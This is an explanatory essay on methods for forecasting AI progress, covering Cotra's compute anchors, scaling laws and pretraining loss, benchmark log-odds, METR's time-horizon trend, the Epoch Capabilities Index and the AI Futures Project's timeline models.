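| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
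| Genome | Training a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion seconds of life comes to 10²⁴ operations. Evolution comes to about 10⁴¹. The three neural network anchors fall between these extremes and depend on a calculation about training:

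training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

When a model is trained to predict the next word, each prediction can be checked immediately. If a model were trained to run a company, the results of its decisions might not be known for months, and each example would use far more computation. Making this delay, or horizon, a thousand times longer means that training requires a thousand times as much computation.

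Cotra combined the weighted anchors with projections of hardware, spending and algorithms. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, that this number would double about every 2.5 years, and that algorithms would improve at a similar pace. The hardware and algorithm rates in the first row of the growth table match these assumptions. She estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median date of about 2050.

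Two years later, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%. Her odds had tripled, which she took to mean that her new observations and reasoning had a likelihood ratio of about three.

Much of that came from reasoning rather than new evidence. In 2020 Cotra had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote scientist does. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine learning research, since this would speed up AI progress. A smaller model with faster feedback might manage that, so she lowered the computing requirement. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how many operations a dollar bought in 2020. At the first row's rates, that is equivalent to about two and a half years. The new evidence about capability was that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that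 some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. In the other direction, she was surprised that language models had found so few commercial uses.

### Whether the anchors hold anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors have little to do with how people will build AI. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The brain's computation might be just as irrelevant, because how much computation a machine needs depends on what its designers know. Moravec's failed prediction for 2010 also started from an estimate of the brain's computing power.

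In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Cotra's report had assumed that a model with N adjustable numbers needs data in proportion to N^0.8, but the new result put it in proportion to N. Because she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, the data requirement went up, and she counted this as a reason for a later date. One reader found this very odd. Developers had learned to train better models with the same computation and could still use the old recipe, so the reader didn't see how the news could delay AI. Cotra's answer was consistent with her framework, but the reader's complaint about the framework seems right to me, because an anchor that gives a later date when training becomes more efficient is measuring the wrong thing.

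The lifetime and evolution anchors also differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which puts their dates 43 years apart at the first row's growth rates. The median therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he used the report mainly to bound the date. If projected compute passes most of the anchors within this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is more than a century away. This defence is reasonable, but using the report this way doesn't help distinguish 2035 from 2050.

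In hindsight, Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress, one of her less discussed inputs, caused more trouble than the anchors. When she wrote the report, the best-known measurement showed that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She deliberately assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Over six years, her slower rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, multiplies a training run's effective computation by about five, while a sixfold yearly gain multiplies it by about 47,000. The gap is nearly four orders of magnitude, or about ten years at the first row's rates.

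The sixfold figure may be too high for this purpose. Matching an existing model with less compute is usually easier than building a better one, partly because developers can train the new model on the existing one's outputs. The benefit of a new algorithm can also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by four at 10²⁵. Effective compute then has no single value, because the ratio between the compute that old and new methods need changes with scale.

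The anchors are almost no help in forecasting the next two years. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she was unsure what her framework implied about very near-term progress, and compared the problem to guessing how well a mouse would code if people had bred it for coding. To forecast next year's abilities from compute, a forecaster has to estimate how much better a larger training run will make a model at prediction, and then what that improvement will enable the model to do.

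### From compute to prediction error

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's average prediction error over many tokens is its *loss*, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

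Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers add computation, data and model size. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes these *scaling laws* as power laws, which appear as straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. The DeepMind study fitted the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. With the study's estimates of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, a developer who uses ten times as much compute and divides it well between size and data removes about 30% of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, so equal improvements cost more and more.

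A scaling law is reliable mainly for one training method and one kind of data. It can't predict a better method, and it may fail when developers run short of good text. Outsiders also rarely know how much compute a company used. OpenAI plotted its published losses against dates, which mixes the effect of larger runs with that of better algorithms. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training operations instead.

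### From prediction error to useful ability

The second step is weaker. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems or completing tasks, which can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. A forecaster who knew only their losses would have expected the two models to be about equally capable.

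In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the same effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on a combined benchmark index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, about half of progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss.

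Even with a perfect forecast of both stages, we would not know which abilities appear at which loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. When Yudkowsky saw the chart, he pointed out that nobody had predicted the mathematics would come at 0.76.

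### A sudden fall in loss

These figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026. In it, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

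The earlier period was unusually slow for pretraining, so the faster decline in loss does not show that AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and reasoning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, some of the fall in 2026 reflects progress made in earlier years. Averaged over February 2024 to November 2026, the fitted decline is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate.

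The measurement could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, but OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. The sample is also entirely code, so training on more code might lower this loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

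Loss accelerated, but two broader capability indices didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. This is only a hypothesis. For now, a forecaster predicting benchmark scores should give more weight to the steadier trend in those scores than to loss.

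### When the training runs are smaller than expected

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led early research on scaling laws, responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's very largest models may be exceptions that used more.

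This matters to outsiders who infer a company's algorithmic progress. They usually take the improvement in capability, subtract the part that extra compute should explain, and credit the rest to algorithms. Suppose an analyst was right about a company's compute three years ago but now overestimates it tenfold. The analyst will then underestimate the gain from algorithms by a factor of ten over the three years, or about 2.2 per year. If the estimates had always been ten times too high, however, the inferred growth rate would be right. To correct such estimates, outsiders need to know when the error began as well as how large it is.

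Kaplan's account weakens the main attraction of compute-based forecasts, which is that their inputs seem easy to project. Sarma and colleagues argue that compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from hardware economics and capital investment. A forecaster can still use chip orders and data centres under construction to estimate roughly how much computing power companies will have in 2028, but not what algorithms will exist. If algorithms contribute most of the growth, she can project the smaller contribution much better than the larger one. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it for experiments. A shortage of chips would therefore be a reason to expect slower progress even if training runs stayed small.

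IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also predicts that capabilities may improve faster as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs. Pachocki similarly thinks a burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. A projection that assumes algorithmic progress will continue at its past rate leaves out this possibility.

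Pachocki also expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the 2026 rate, or in roughly three years at the earlier rate. A forecaster who accepts gw's explanation should expect a time between those two, and could reasonably think OpenAI will probably reach the range by the end of 2028. She would still have to guess what a model with that loss could do.

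## Extrapolating from benchmarks and task length

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure abilities directly, so a forecaster who extrapolates them doesn't have to guess what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Her projection still depends heavily on the scale, the starting point and how far ahead she looks.

### Percentages and log-odds

Extending percentage scores in a straight line eventually produces impossible forecasts. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI gives the best score as 2.0% near the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later. Adding the same 38.7 points each year gives 79% at the end of 2026 and 118% at the end of 2027. Scores on a fixed test tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A weak model solves only the few easiest problems, so early improvements barely raise the score. Scores climb quickly once models can handle problems of average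 difficulty, then slow down when only the hardest are left.

Converting scores to *log-odds* straightens much of this curve. For a score p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 2% has −3.9, and a score of 98% has +3.9. Suppose each unit of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by the same amount. If all the problems are about equally hard, steady growth in ability then produces a straight line in log-odds. Todd admits to having missed this in early 2025, when he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Near the top of the scale, the equivalent step is to halve the failures, for example by going from 90% to 95%.

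On FrontierMath, log-odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38 during 2025, a gain of 3.52 (before rounding). An equal gain in 2026 would bring them to 3.14, or a score of 96%, by the end of the year. The best score had already reached 94% by September 2026, so the method seems to have worked very well.

However, OpenAI's o3 model had reached 24% in December 2024. A forecaster who starts from that score finds a gain of only 0.78 in 2025, and the same method then predicts just 60% for the end of 2026.

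| Score at the end of 2024 | Gain in log-odds in 2025 | Log-odds projection for end of 2026 | Straight-line projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (before o3) | 3.52 | 96% | 79% |
| 24% (after o3) | 0.78 | 60% | 57% |

Moving the starting point by a few weeks changes the projection by 36 points, more than switching between log-odds and a straight line does. Starting from 2% counts o3's jump as part of a normal year's progress, while starting from 24% leaves it out. A forecaster with only two scores can't tell which starting point is right. She should fit her line to several years of scores if they exist, and otherwise show how the projection changes when she moves the first point.

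The scores are also not quite comparable, because the 40.7% is from the first version of the benchmark and the 94% is from the second, where models score higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI released the second version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five, leaving 295, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

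A rough calculation assumes that no model could get credit for a flawed problem. The highest possible score on the first version was then about 57%, so 40.7% was equivalent to 71% on the sound problems. Rescaling the other scores in the same way raises the two projections for the end of 2026 from 60% and 96% to 89% and 99%. The real correction is probably smaller, because models may still have given the expected answer to some flawed problems. But the corrected problems could explain much of why the projection from 24% appeared to fail.

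Comparing scores on the second version alone is cleaner. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 87% in June, and the best score was 94% by September, a gain of about 0.85 in log-odds in roughly three months. At that pace, the gain over a year would be about 3.4, close to the 3.52 measured from the lower starting point. The estimate is noisy because a model at 94% fails only about 18 problems, and a handful of them could change the result considerably.

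Forecasters also can't apply the rate of progress on one benchmark to another. Measured from scores before o3, the gain in 2025 was about 2.1 on Cybench, which tests professional cybersecurity puzzles, but only 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests small software repairs. Flawed questions also limit the scores models can reach on some tests. Epoch AI cites estimates of a 5 to 10% error rate on SWE-bench Verified, so extrapolating a log-odds trend towards 99% will probably fail there.

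### How METR measures task length

Time horizons avoid the 100% ceiling, because there is always a longer task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates them. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. METR then runs the AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. With t for the length of a task, the curve is

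P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives a 50% chance of success when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b), because an 80% chance of success is odds of four to one.

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.84, and the curve implies that the model succeeds at 91% of one-hour tasks, 64% of eight-hour tasks and 32% of forty-hour tasks, with a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

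The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and perhaps take somebody who knows the project much less.

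### From seven months to less than four

METR's original paper of March 2025 found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That summer, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of at least eight hours instead of 14. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was then 131 days, or 4.3 months.

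This set also soon had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. This lies entirely inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so METR could not tell from its data which model was better. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR has warned since May 2026 that it can't measure reliably above that length with version 1.1.

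On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

The new measurement gives a fair test of the earlier trends. At the end of 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The faster trend, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, implied about 35 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the faster trend was nearly right, although METR used different tasks for the new measurement. Anyone who assumed that the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 would fade underestimated the horizon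 by a factor of two after one year.

An error in the doubling time grows with distance. If the horizon is now H and doubles every d months, after m months it will be

H × 2^(m/d)

The table starts from 40 hours at the end of 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 400 hours | 130 hours | 3 |
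| 2 years | 4,100 hours (2 working years) | 430 hours | 9 |
| 5 years | 4.2 million hours (2,100 working years) | 15,000 hours (8 working years) | 270 |

The starting point is also uncertain, but that error doesn't grow with the length of the forecast. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the bottom. For a one-year forecast, this uncertainty matters more than the choice between the two doubling times. After about 20 months the doubling time matters more, and by five years it matters far more. A forecaster can therefore use the trend fairly confidently for 2027 but can learn almost nothing from it about 2031. It is also unclear what a task of 2,100 working years would be, since METR counts only work that people can't simply split into independent pieces.

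The trend has held up better than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same proportion, the horizons are too long but double just as fast. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to rule out such a bias.

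### Faster than exponential?

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows 14-fold in a year, compared with tenfold under constant doubling. METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the two. After two years, the horizon has grown about 1,400-fold instead of 100-fold. After three years, the formula gives an infinite horizon, because infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months.

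METR's original paper compared how well exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves fit data from models released up to March 2025. The exponential fit much better than the linear curve or the hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Growth has become faster since then, so the dispute is now over whether it sped up once or is still speeding up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, including the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. For those three, two separate straight lines predicted best, which suggests that the pace changed once rather than continuously. The change came at about the time companies introduced *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.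 If shifting computing power into reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the speed-up should weaken once that training already takes a large share of the computing budget.

The best evidence for continuing acceleration is METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in the past year, because METR compared it with a period that was already fast. Cotra points out that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's range for the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, and 1.3 would be a fairly modest change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

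Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks of two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons rose from two minutes to 30 would have shown rapid growth in task length without improving much. This can't explain the doublings since August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was already above two hours, but it means that a change in doubling time can come from the tasks as well as from the models.

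Most of this dispute matters little for a forecast about 2027, because even the accelerating curve is only about 40% above the constant one after a year. Someone who uses the trend to predict when AGI will arrive has to address the dispute, because the two curves are very far apart by 2029.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the name of a scale that combines nearly 40 of them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. The method, described in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, using

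score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

This is the log-odds method applied to many tests at once. A model that answers almost everything correctly on an old test and has just begun to succeed at a new one links the two tests, so Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

According to Epoch AI, the best models improved on this scale by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar but smaller change in METR's horizons, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Reasoning models seem to account for much of the change. Epoch AI calculated that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning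 have gained only 6 points a year.

The acceleration is probably real, since it shows up in both measures, but the measures aren't fully independent. People usually build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade and just out of reach of current models. If those tasks happen to suit the next training method, every index built from them will rise faster at the same time. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the slower early rate is known less precisely than the recent one.

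To forecast with the index, she can add about 15 points to the best current score and use a benchmark's fitted curve to convert the total into a percentage. But 15 may no longer be right. METR found, partly from the ECI, that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, which would mean roughly 30 points a year if the company had previously kept pace with the best models. OpenAI's models showed no comparable speed-up on broad indices in 2026. A range of 15 to 30 points would cover both.

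### Training for the test

Companies train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the length range that determined how recent models compared. Most of them were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises. A company could buy training data for such tasks, and solving one or two more would lengthen its model's time horizon considerably. The post doesn't accuse anyone of targeting METR's chart, but companies have commercial reasons to improve these skills and may well do so without improving others as much.

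This is a strong objection to treating a time horizon as a measure of general intelligence. It is a much weaker objection to using the trend to forecast next year's coding ability, because the same companies will probably still want better coding models then. If their priorities changed, that forecast could also be wrong.

*Contamination* is a more direct problem. It occurs when a model has seen the test's questions or answers in training, so its score partly reflects memory. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems used for testing in the hardest section, Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. A much higher score on the 28 than on the 20 would be a warning sign of contamination. But OpenAI's access can't explain the leading scores in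 June 2026, because they came from Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test whose answers models can't have memorized, because it uses 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. AI must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

The new test also helps with saturation. Once models score 94%, a forecaster can correctly predict that next year's score will be close to 100% and learn nothing about progress. New tests make progress measurable again, but they interrupt the series of scores, as FrontierMath's change of version did. METR's longer tasks have the same drawback.

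### Clean tasks and messy work

The best-supported objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. METR chooses tasks with clear instructions that a computer can mark. Its own researchers found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update included some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

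Naam tried to measure the gap with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, benchmarks implied time horizons for their models that were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes.

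Critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which could greatly reduce a horizon measured at 80% success. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted earlier for Mythos Preview, that would shorten the 80% horizon from about three hours to 36 minutes. This is a fivefold drop, so impossible tasks could explain part of Naam's 33-fold gap but probably not all of it. Naam's 26.7 hours is also an estimate from ECI scores, not a METR measurement, so part of the gap could come from the conversion.

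A constant gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work would do little harm to a forecast of growth. Even if horizons were 33 times shorter on real work, they could still double every 3.6 months. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different, which supports using the data to forecast growth. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company isn't enough to establish a trend, but a forecaster should be more confident about METR's next measurement than about how much more work an office can hand over to AI.

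### What a timeline claim adds to the trends

For a forecaster who knows these trends, a timeline claim is mainly useful for judging whether the pace will change. Suppose she thinks the time horizon is equally likely to double every 3.6 months or every seven months in 2027. Averaging the number of doublings gives her a horizon of about 230 hours by the end of 2027. She then hears someone with information she lacks predict early AGI, and she judges that this person would be 2.5 times as likely to predict it if the faster pace will continue as if it won't. Her probability of the faster pace rises from 50% to 71%, and her estimate of the horizon rises to about 290 hours.

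That is a 27% increase in a quantity whose present value is uncertain by a factor of six. The same claim would more than triple her estimate for the end of 2031. It would change almost nothing for FrontierMath, because the score will probably be close to 100% next year regardless of when AGI arrives.

Even the 27% increase is justified only if the claimant did more than extend METR's chart. Asking the claimant what doubling time they expect in 2027 would be more useful, since METR's measurements could show within a year whether the answer was roughly right.

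## Timeline models and scenarios

A forecaster can extend METR's trend to estimate the length of tasks AI will be able to complete in 2027. To predict when AGI will arrive, she also has to decide what task length would be enough and whether the trend will change once AI does much of the research behind it. Timeline models are built to estimate both. The best-known come from the AI Futures Project, which published one with AI 2027 in April 2025 and a rebuilt version, the AI Futures Model, that December.

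### From task length to an automated coder

The AI 2027 model predicted the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group mainly extended the trend in time horizons and guessed what horizon an AI would need to take over all coding. It also adjusted for AI speeding up research in the meantime and for unreleased models being ahead of public ones.

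Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to faster-than-exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. With the other inputs at their medians, the forecast date for a superhuman coder was January 2027 under faster-than-exponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth, a difference of 20 months.

His main argument for the faster curve is that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which a constant doubling time can never produce. He also thinks an AI needs fewer new skills to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks.

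In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed largely at this curve. Each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite by a fixed date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. An AI that started with a horizon a thousand times shorter would need about ten more doublings but would reach the same level only 11 months later. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and that the authors had given little reason for choosing it.

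The authors accepted some of the criticism and corrected the model. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 by July 2025, partly because of the corrections. In December the AI Futures Project described further faults, including a bug in how the model estimated AI's effect on research and a failure to allow for diminishing returns. But Lifland kept the faster curve and now gives it 90% weight. He says his belief in it rests on the argument about infinite horizons and doesn't depend much on past data. That argument is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the curve to bend sharply by 2027 rather than 2040, so titotal's objection still counts against the early dates.

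Lifland concedes that the shape of the curve is one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree wildly about how capable an automated coder must be. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years is a 1,200-fold increase, or about ten more doublings, which would take almost three and a half years at four months per doubling.

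### How AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Model predicts the time horizon from effective compute rather than from the date. Effective compute and the horizon both grow more slowly if chip production, investment or hiring slows down, and faster if AI speeds up research.

AI first speeds up research by writing code, which lets researchers run experiments sooner. They still need computing power for the experiments, so additional coding helps less and less. Later, AI also gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the group calls *research taste*. The research makes training more efficient, which raises effective compute and produces a better AI for the next round of research. Good ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress.

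A large gain in coding can therefore produce a much smaller gain in research. Suppose coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of its former time, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its coding could still have sped up by much more than that.

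The pace of AI progress after full automation depends on whether each doubling of AI's effect on research takes less time than the last. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took four months, ten would take 13 months. In the median case of the newer model, each would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste were improving, and the same ten doublings would take almost nine years. The full model is faster because it also includes growing computing power and better coding. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an automated coder.

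Chan and colleagues describe a similar condition using *returns to research effort*, or r. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. The biggest unknown is whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion.

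People agree more about the order of events than about their speed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described AI first becoming good at coding and then gradually taking over research. Their predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so those who dismiss the question may be underrepresented. For a forecast covering the next two years, the disputed later stages matter much less than how fast AI is taking over coding.

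### A model with three numbers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a much simpler method, based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a fixed rate. If uplift is now u and doubles its excess over 1 every d months, it reaches 20, Kokotajlo's guess for an automated coder, after

d × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months

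Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder's arrival around May 2028, counting from August 2026. The table shows the number of months for other inputs.

| Coding uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
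|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

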